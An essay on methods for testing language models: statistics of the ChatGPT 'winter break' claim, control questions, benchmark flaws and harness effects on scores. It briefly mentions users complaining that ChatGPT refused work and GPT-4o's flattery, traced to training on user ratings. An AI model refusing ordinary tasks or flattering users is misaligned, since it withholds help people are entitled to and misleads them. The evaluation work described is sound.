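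Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this. He used OpenAI's programming interface, which let him write the hidden instructions himself, to tell GPT-4 Turbo that it was either May or December. He gave it the same coding task each time and collected 477 answers for each month. According to the post that Willison reproduced, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the date had no effect.

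So tiny a p-value sounds like a big effect, but it mostly reflects the number of answers. The size of the effect can be worked out from the figures Lynch gave. His test, a t-test, divides the difference between the averages by the standard error of that difference. With 477 answers a side, a two-sided p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a ratio of about 5.2. The rest follows:

difference = 4,298 − 4,086 = 212 characters, or 4.9 per cent

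standard error = 212 / 5.2 ≈ 41 characters

standard deviation of answer lengths = 41 × √(477/2) ≈ 630 characters

effect size = 212 / 630 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations.

By convention, that is a small to medium effect. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 130 to 290 characters. If the lengths follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen May answer would be longer than a randomly chosen December one about 59 times in 100, which is too small a difference to notice in ordinary use.

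Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, made the same point. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that he could not reproduce the result and thought the difference too small for users to notice. The only account of how many answers he tested is second-hand. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication with 80 answers per month and a p-value of about 0.089. It doesn't name who ran the replication, but it says they used ChainForge, Arawjo's own tool, so it was probably his.

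Eighty answers per month were too few to detect the effect reliably. If the true effect was the size Lynch had measured, a t-test had only about a 56 per cent chance of reaching the 5 per cent significance threshold, a probability called the test's power. If the true effect was at the low end of Lynch's interval, the power was only about 26 per cent. The replication needed about 140 answers per month to have 80 per cent power for an effect of the size Lynch measured.

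The two results may be compatible. A p-value of 0.089 from 80 answers in each group implies a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, or 170 characters if the spread was the same as in Lynch's data. The Ximalaya summary doesn't give the direction of the difference. If answers were again shorter in December, the replication's confidence interval runs from about −30 to 370 characters, which includes both zero and Lynch's 212. If they were longer in December, the two results seriously conflict. "No significant difference" fits either case, so a replication should report its averages as well as its p-value.

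*Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports a second objection from Arawjo. He called Lynch's test invalid because the answer lengths do not follow a bell curve, and he found no difference with a test that doesn't need that assumption. I don't think this objection is enough to defend the null result. A t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 answers come close to a bell curve even when the individual lengths do not. The lengths would have to be extremely far from a bell curve for a ratio of 5.2 to arise by chance.

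A better objection is that Lynch used only one coding prompt. His 954 answers make it very hard to believe that the date had no effect on that prompt. But almost any change to a model's instructions will alter its average answer length a little, and a t-test will detect the change if there are enough answers. Suppose that switching the date shifts the average length by a different amount on every task, and that these shifts average zero, with a standard deviation of 200 characters. Then nearly three tasks in ten would show a shift as large as Lynch's, and about half of those shifts would be towards shorter answers in December. Lynch also compared only two months, so even if the effect held across many tasks, it might have come from something about May, or from the number 12.

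Lynch could have tested the general claim for about the same money (28 dollars, according to the Ximalaya summary). He could have taken 50 coding tasks and collected ten answers to each task for each month, 1,000 in all. He could then have calculated the difference between the months for each task and tested whether the 50 differences averaged out to zero. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions. On the assumptions above, the standard error would have been about 49 characters, not much larger than the 41 he had for a single task, and the result would have applied to coding tasks in general.

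Lynch claimed less than some of the press coverage did. He ends his post, as thegeek.games quotes it, by asking whether others can reproduce the result. Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* presented the finding as proof and misreported characters as tokens. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* described the model as about 5 per cent "less productive", though a shorter program can do the same job as a longer one. But Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis unproven.

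I think at least one expert also made a mistake. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that the difference was small overall, "so it could well just be due to chance". But a small difference can still be far too consistent to be due to chance, and on that one prompt it was. Zaharia would have been right if he meant that Lynch could have picked, by chance, a prompt that showed a difference.

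The experiment did not explain users' complaints that ChatGPT was refusing work, because an answer that is 5 per cent shorter is not a refusal.

### James Bach's repeated trials

Bach is a software tester and consultant who teaches testing outside universities. His method suits amateurs because it needs no answer key. He gives a model a text and asks it to list every item of some kind, such as the people named in it, and repeats the request at least ten times. He then asks the model, again at least ten times, whether each item that appeared on any list is in the text. A reliable model would produce identical lists and never deny an item it had listed.

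He scores the lists by their miss rate, which is

1 − (items found in all the lists together) / (different items × number of lists).

If ten lists each contain one item, and all ten items are different, the miss rate is 90 per cent. A second score, repudiation, measures how often the model denies an item it had listed.

In October 2025 Bach applied the method to a page with four recipes, asking for the ingredients of the apple pie. He tested four models at three temperatures with two versions of the prompt, using 6,310 prompts in total. The longer version added two sentences telling the model to ignore the other recipes. With the shorter version, most of the models mixed in ingredients from the onion soup or the beef Wellington. GPT-4.1 did the task well and never denied an ingredient it had listed. Llama listed ingredients and then denied every one when Bach asked directly, with both prompts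 and at every temperature.

Google's Gemma produced the oddest result, which Bach says he cannot explain. With the longer prompt it denied only egg, and did so every time. With the shorter prompt it listed egg ten times and never denied it. If Bach asked ten times under each prompt, a split of ten denials against none would arise by chance about once in 92,000 tries. Something strange could have turned up for any of many ingredients, in any of 24 combinations of model, temperature and prompt. But even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 comparisons, the probability is about 1 in 90, so the egg effect is probably real. This conclusion calls for some caution because repeated answers at temperature zero are nearly identical.

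Bach's work is more disciplined than most amateur testing because he fixed the procedure in advance, repeated everything, varied the settings and reported which models did well. In *Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (2025), he links to his results, offers the raw data on demand and invites criticism. He also agrees with a commenter that such results are hard to generalise. All 6,310 prompts concerned one page of recipes, so the experiment has the same limit as Lynch's. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers are not necessarily accurate.

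Testing more texts would help, but it takes time. One earlier test, on the noun phrases in a single press release, needed 1,420 calls to one model. Bach wanted to run 500 variations of that test and estimated that they would take his desktop computer about a year.

### Error bars in professional papers

Professionals often skip these steps too. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations, where the custom was to print the highest score in bold. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but he thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored clustering.

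In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the best survey of the practice, 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact figure is uncertain because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the survey's questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The survey stops at 2024, so it cannot show whether Miller's advice changed anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the missing statistics do not make every reported difference noise. A gap of 20 points on a benchmark with 5,000 questions, for example, hardly needs a test.

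Blackwell and colleagues say that few benchmark studies quantify uncertainty partly because repeated runs take so much time and money. But an uncertainty interval for a benchmark that has already been run costs nothing to compute, so expense can't be the whole explanation.

In a 2026 paper, Arawjo, now at the Université de Montréal, describes a mistake that both amateurs and professionals can make, which is to let a second model grade the answers and then run statistics on its grades. If the grader is slightly biased towards one side, for instance because it scores longer answers higher, more data will only make the false result look more certain. This can happen even when the grader agrees closely with human judges. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical grades, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was almost perfect. He proposes that a person grade a random sample of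 at least 15 answers and that the discrepancies be used to correct the rest. He also concedes that ChainForge, the tool apparently used in the failed winter break replication, draws its bar charts without error bars, "inviting overconfident decisions".

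## How can a tester tell a reasoning flaw from a quirk of the question?

Even if a model gets a question wrong 50 times out of 50, its reasoning may not be the cause. The way the software splits up words may have hidden the letters the question was about. The model may have repeated the answer to a more famous puzzle. The question may have two sensible readings, or a different wording may bring out the right answer. A tester can check each explanation with a control question that differs from the failing question in a single respect. If that change removes the failure, it probably points to the cause.

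### Tokens and the letters in "strawberry"

Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs. Most people attribute this error to tokens, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) explain in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. GPT-4 receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", and nothing in those three tokens shows how they are spelled, so the model has to learn each spelling from its training text. It has to do this for many tokens, because a capital letter or a bracket changes how the word is split. The variants of "strawberry" that Rabe and colleagues list use 22 different tokens.

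The usual control is to have the model spell out the word. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking the model to list the letters in order, then asking how many Rs are in the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o passed. This result is consistent with the token explanation but doesn't prove it, because the control both separates the letters and makes the model work in steps.

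Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the two changes separately. They took 500 random words and asked nine models how often a given letter occurred in each. GPT-4o was right 82 per cent of the time, and the others scored between 27 and 61 per cent. They then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in another test fed the word in one letter at a time. Neither method generally improved accuracy, and some models did worse. But when GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it got every counting task right. Xu and Ma conclude that tokens are not the cause of the errors.

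Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, also attribute the errors to counting. Models made most of their errors on letters that occur more than once in a word. One possible reason is that most letters occur once or not at all, so models tend to give those answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports this pattern in small open versions of Gemma and Qwen, which gave the same count, typically 1, for almost every word. But a model that could not recover the letters might fall back on the same guess, so this result does not rule out tokens as the cause.

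The best evidence that tokens matter comes from Rabe and colleagues, who trained two small models on the same data but also gave one of them the spelling of each token. That model counted letters correctly 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the other. Missing spelling information therefore explains part of the failure, though even the better model was usually wrong. Tokens may matter more for tasks other than counting. *CharBench* (2025), a large set of questions about letters, found only a weak link between tokens and counting errors, but models were worse at locating letters in long tokens.

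A correct answer also needs a control. By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers by making small changes, such as adding an extra R to the word. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models on the original question. Their evidence is a handful of selected screenshots, which don't show how often chatbots get the altered questions wrong.

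### Memory of a famous puzzle

In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon looks at the boy and says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Suppose a tester changes the riddle so that the father survives, and states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. If a model still answers "his mother", its answer is right for the original riddle but wrong for the changed one.

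Hobbyists collect such alterations. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public repository, contains slightly changed versions of famous riddles, thought experiments and paradoxes. A model should solve each one as written. The river-crossing puzzle is easy to alter this way. In the standard version, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. He can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, so he needs seven crossings. If the boat can hold all three, he needs only one. A model that still describes seven has probably repeated the standard solution.

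To test this explanation, the tester keeps the altered puzzle's logic but replaces everything that recalls the original. The farmer becomes a laboratory technician who has to take three chemicals upstairs in a lift. She can't leave certain pairs together unattended, but the lift holds all three. If the model now answers "one trip", it can do the reasoning, and the famous version was interfering. If it still answers seven, memory of the original puzzle is a less likely explanation. Each disguise changes many words at once, so some detail of the new story could have affected the answer. Testing three or four versions with different settings makes that unlikely.

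Some people would still reasonably call the original error a reasoning flaw, because the model did not account for the question's wording. But that flaw is different from being unable to plan a river crossing, and it predicts failures on different questions.

### Ambiguous wording

A tester asks how many months have 28 days, and the model answers "one". The tester marks this wrong because every month has at least 28 days. But in ordinary conversation "have 28 days" often means "have exactly 28 days", so the model's answer is defensible.

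Testers are bad judges of their own wording because they know what they meant. They can check it by giving the question, unchanged, to people who have not seen it. If those people disagree, the model's answer is weak evidence about its reasoning, and the tester should rewrite the question. Asking people also helps keep testers from overestimating how well people would do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers examine machines' scores sceptically but rarely examine the human standard, and so compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

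People being compared with a model need to work under the same conditions as the model. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from image recognition. Some programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People shown such a pattern would describe bars and swirls, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the programs' labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance. A tester who requires a one-word answer from a chatbot should require one from her friends too, and should not let them ask clarifying questions.

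### Poor elicitation

In 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that sampling answers from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. If a model often solves a problem that it is unlikely to solve by luck, it must have some way of solving it. If it fails, the cause may be poor elicitation, the choice of wording, settings and tools used to bring out what a system can do, and another prompt might have worked. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020) likewise argues that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

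Early criticism of GPT-3 supports this argument. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics, looked for questions GPT-3 would fail by trying them in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on a modified version of the model. GPT-3 itself answered half of the failed questions correctly when Douglas Summers-Stay tried them. Some of the reported failures also came from using a temperature of zero, which can turn a frequent error into a constant one. According to a comment in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, the model would almost always have given the right answer in those cases if it had generated several answers and kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability.

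A tester can check for poor elicitation in three ways: reword the question, give the model a few solved examples first, or let it write out its working. Each is worth trying separately because they can give different results. In Xu and Ma's study, four paraphrases written by people and one prompt improved by Claude did not fix letter counting. Reasoning before answering helped more reliably than solved examples. Reasoning first gives the model more to build on, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

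Successful prompts need checking too. A tester who tries 50 wordings of the strawberry question may find one that pushes the model towards 3 whatever the word is. She can check this by trying the same wording on "banana" and "committee". And if her prompt includes the difficult step, such as a reminder that "berry" has two Rs, she has done part of the reasoning herself.

### Competence and performance

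Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, uses a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics to describe the general problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because she never learned the language lacks the competence.

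Psychologists who study infants and animals constantly have to make this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers measured how long babies looked at things, which needs no skill with the hands. The babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float, which showed that they did know something about gravity.

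A fairer test can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to one, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the capacity for language. Firestone gives a similar example from machine vision. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same. People find the second task easy and had the same two answers to choose from, so no obvious handicap explained the networks' failure.

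Applied without limits, this distinction could excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always claim that another wording would have worked. The infant and chimpanzee studies suggest a way to prevent this. The researchers named a specific handicap, such as clumsy hands or the wrong vocal tract, and designed a test that removed it. Someone who blames a model's failure on tokens or wording should likewise say which control question the model will pass. If the model fails that question too, the explanation loses its support.

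A practical reply is that a reliable reasoner should not need the right wording. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell which of two wordings produced the correct one. If a model solves a problem under one phrasing and fails under another that is equally clear, it may be able to solve the problem, but its users can't depend on it. A tester who claims that a model can't solve a problem has to search seriously for a prompt that works. Showing that the model is unreliable doesn't require that search, because the tester can make changes to the question that should not affect the answer and count how often they do.

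### The "Alice in Wonderland" study

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made such a count in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They are professional researchers, but a careful amateur with patience and a little money could use their method. In May 2024 they released their puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

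The researchers used four versions of the puzzle. Alice had 3 brothers and 6 sisters (correct answer 7), 4 brothers and 2 sisters (3), 1 brother and 4 sisters (5), or 4 brothers and 1 sister (2). They combined each version with different instructions, asking the model to solve the problem, to think carefully and check its work, or to give only the answer. They ran every combination at least 30 times on each model.

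Most models were right less than 40 per cent of the time, and some were never right. The exceptions were GPT-4o at 59 per cent, Claude 3 Opus at 51 and GPT-4 at 48. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, but almost always wrong when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters, whichever instructions it was given.

To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question.

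| Control question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Understanding family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choosing and doing a simple addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Recognising that Alice is a girl and counting her |

Models that had almost always failed the original did well on all three control questions, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is an especially good control because, in the version with 4 sisters and 1 brother, it has the same opening sentence and the same answer, 5, as the original. The failure therefore can't come from how the model reads the words or numbers, or from an inability to add one to four. That leaves the step of seeing the family from the brother's side. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models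 did not recognise the same problem when its details changed, which they call a generalisation deficit.

The sibling puzzle is ambiguous because it assumes that all the children have the same parents. The study addresses this with another version, which replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that they are all friends with one another and have no other friends. The models' scores still varied widely on this version.

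The researchers say that their four versions differ only in their numbers, but two mention brothers first and two mention sisters first. The study therefore doesn't show whether the numbers or the order caused the swings. Neither should matter to a good reasoner, so the swings are still a fault. The low temperature of 0.1 may have exaggerated them, although the researchers report that the main pattern held at other settings. They also acknowledge that their puzzles are not varied enough, so the results don't show how models reason in general.

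Memory could also explain a model's success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the puzzle, solved nearly all the original versions. But it did badly on an unpublished version that gave Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers and asked how many brothers Alice had. The researchers suspected that the original puzzle had got into its training data. To test whether this could produce the same pattern, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. Its score rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions, but it still did badly on the one with Bob. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

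The study also covers reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. These did much better on average than the largest conventional models, which scored below 20 per cent across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, but most of their scores still varied widely between versions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems and 59 per cent of the friends puzzles. A smaller model derived from it scored 94 per cent on the mathematics and 0.3 per cent on the friends puzzles. A still smaller model from the same family scored 11 per cent on the friends puzzles, so the model that scored 0.3 per cent may have had some particular difficulty with this question, which a separate control should test.

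In the paper's detailed results, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70 per cent and their scores swung only weakly, but the introduction lists o3-mini among the models that swung strongly. The researchers could not rule out leaked questions for either model. The study's core models came out in January 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not describe the systems people use in late 2026. Testers can still use the same method on those newer systems by varying a simple problem and adding matched controls.

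### A procedure for amateurs

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot this question: "Nadia reaches the platform when her watch, which runs ten minutes fast, shows 9:45. Her train leaves on time at 9:40. Has she missed it?" The real time is 9:35, so she hasn't missed it. The chatbot answers that she has in 18 of 20 fresh conversations. The tester suspects that it can't correct for a wrong clock. This example and its results are invented.

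1. **Ask people.** She puts the question to eight friends. Six say that Nadia is in time, but two ask whether the watch gains ten minutes every day. The tester changes "runs ten minutes fast" to "is ten minutes ahead of the real time", and eight new people all answer correctly. The chatbot still fails 17 times out of 20.

2. **Test the parts.** She asks what the real time is when a watch ten minutes ahead shows 9:45. She then asks whether someone who arrives at 9:35 has missed a 9:40 train. The chatbot gets both right every time, so her first theory was wrong. It can correct for a wrong clock when the question asks for the real time.

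3. **Change how the question looks.** She writes the times in words, in case the chatbot's tokens split the figures awkwardly. It still fails.

4. **Disguise it.** She writes about a parcel on a scale that reads 100 grams too high. The scale shows 1,050 grams, and parcels over 1,000 grams cost extra. The chatbot says that the parcel costs extra, so the failure does not depend on watches, trains or a half-remembered puzzle about them.

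5. **Help it, without giving away the difficult step.** Rewording makes no difference. When she asks the chatbot to write out its working before it answers, it is right 19 times out of 20. She does not tell it to find the real time first, because that would solve the problem for it.

6. **Predict new results.** Her new theory is that the chatbot compares the displayed reading with the limit and ignores the correction. She writes 12 fresh questions about clocks, scales and thermometers. In six of them the correction changes the answer, and in the other six it does not. She asks each question once. The chatbot gets all six right where the correction makes no difference, and only one right where it does. If the two kinds were equally hard for it, a split at least that lopsided in the predicted direction would occur less than one time in 100.

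She can now report that this chatbot, unless asked to show its working, tends to ignore a stated error in an instrument when the question is about something else. She should publish the claim with the 12 questions, the name of the model and the date.

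## What can professional evaluators do that amateurs cannot, and where do they err?

The tester with the watch puzzle needed only a chatbot, some friends and patience. But she could not have shown what in the chatbot's training made it ignore the correction, or whether the company knew about the fault before release. Showing such things takes access or money that ordinary users lack. Amateurs can get some of this access with open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that training produced so that anyone can run a copy.

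### What access and money make possible

Evaluators who get access to a model before release can compare it with the version it will replace. Without both versions, nobody can show that a particular change in training caused a fault. OpenAI could link GPT-4o's flattery to training on users' ratings only because it knew what it had changed. An amateur can test a suspected cause by training a small open-weight model further and seeing whether the fault appears. The Alice puzzle study did this with a small Llama model.

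Access to a model's internal calculations can show how an error arises. If a model miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", its answer does not show whether it recovered the spelling and then miscounted, or never recovered the spelling. Many professionals lack this access too. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, acknowledges that it used most of its models through the developers' programming interfaces and so could not examine their internal states. An amateur who can program can record an open-weight model's calculations, or alter them and see whether the answer changes, but a commercial model may work differently.

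A model's hidden reasoning can show that it reached a right answer in the wrong way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a programming test. To pass one task, a model had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning included the detail that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. The model was recalling the published fix, but anyone who saw only the finished code would have credited it with solving the problem. Amateurs can read the full working of an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, although the written steps may not be what produced the answer.

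Private questions help evaluators tell ability from memory, because a model can't have memorised a question that its developer never saw. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 338 difficult mathematics problems, of which Epoch, a research institute, has published only 12. This protection is incomplete, because OpenAI helped fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. An amateur can write her own questions, but typing one into a company's chatbot gives the company a copy. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the questions stay there.

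Paid experts can find wrong answers in subjects that few people understand. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Open weights don't help an amateur check answers to such problems. Amateurs do better when they stay within subjects they know or choose puzzles whose solutions a short program can check.

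Large budgets let professional evaluators measure rare failures. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 tries without a failure. An amateur can run a small open-weight model for days and pay only for electricity, but the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware.

A fixed version of a model lets testers show that a later version has got worse, because they can put the same questions to both. Companies can withdraw their old versions, but a downloaded model stays the same for as long as its owner keeps the file. The owner also controls settings such as temperature, and Apple's researchers used DeepSeek-R1 when they wanted to control that setting precisely.

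### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet many of its problems were faulty. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

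Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same. The old benchmark was therefore a fair guide to which models were better at mathematics, but it understated how good they all were.

Epoch's own staff found most of these errors, but an outsider found at least one. This outsider, who wrote the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, noticed that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the problem's author agreed. Apparently nobody had reported the error before, even though the problem was public. Outsiders can check only the public problems, less than 4 per cent of the total, because the rest are kept secret to prevent memorisation.

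SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. Each task gives the model a description of the fault and the existing code, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether its repair works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained unfair tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

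Many of those were unfair too. In 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each one, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things beyond the task described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics program, while the tests covered three.

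The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. If all 82 were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

Some models passed tasks partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could recite some of the original repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 recited one repair after an ordinary message that gave it a hint and called the exercise a memory game. Any user who knew about the benchmark could have tried that without special access.

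OpenAI, which had created the benchmark and reported scores on it, found these faults itself and recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. But NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software that runs a test can change the result even when the questions are sound. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions that a player has to work out by trial and error. A program called a harness shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

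| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them. The choice of harness affected scores far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Few amateurs could have produced this table, because the twelve runs together cost about $358,000.

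OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was an outsider to the benchmark but had an obvious interest in higher scores. Its complaint is still credible because ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger gap.

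The Standard score is not exactly a mistake, because ARC Prize wants to compare all models under the same simple conditions and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The clear error was in reporting the results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes people comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

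### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models fail completely once puzzles pass a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and checked every move with a program. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In the river-crossing puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people for more.

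Shojaee and colleagues found that every reasoning model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although most had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

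The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and named the AI model Claude Opus as first author. It pointed out that Apple had marked models as failing for not solving river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution.

This objection was correct, and an amateur programmer could have checked it. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat can be on either of two banks, so there are only 8,192 possible arrangements. A home computer can search them all almost instantly. Apple's program checked whether moves were legal, but evidently nobody had checked that every puzzle had a solution. In a revised paper, Apple dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. It kept its conclusion because most models had already failed at three pairs,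 where a solution exists.

The reply's second objection was that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of room to write the answer. It estimated the number of tokens needed for N disks as

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)²,

on the assumption that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step. With limits of 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek-R1 and 100,000 for o3-mini, the reply concluded that the models had room for seven or eight disks, about where they began to fail.

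This argument has several mistakes. Under its formula, seven disks would need 80,645 tokens, so Claude and DeepSeek-R1 would have room for only six. Yet DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, which would need about 325,000 tokens. Apple asked for a complete list of moves with each solution a model considered, but the formula wrongly assumes a complete list after each move. At five tokens per move, one list takes about 1,300 tokens for eight disks and 20,000 for twelve. Models also made their first wrong move early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. The objection may have been partly right about the largest puzzles, and Apple removed those with more than 12 disks.

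Some critics of the Apple paper blamed small random errors that add up over a long answer. Opus and Lawsen calculate that a model that gets each token right 99.99 per cent of the time will write 10,000 tokens without a mistake in fewer than 37 per cent of attempts. But they rejected this argument because it assumes that models can't recognise their limits and adapt. Apple answered the critics by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it still failed at eight disks. That rules out random token choice as the cause, but a model can also make the same slip every time. Where the errors occur is better evidence. A model that slipped at a steady rate and usually went wrong by about the 40th move would finish the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time. Claude almost always finished them, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

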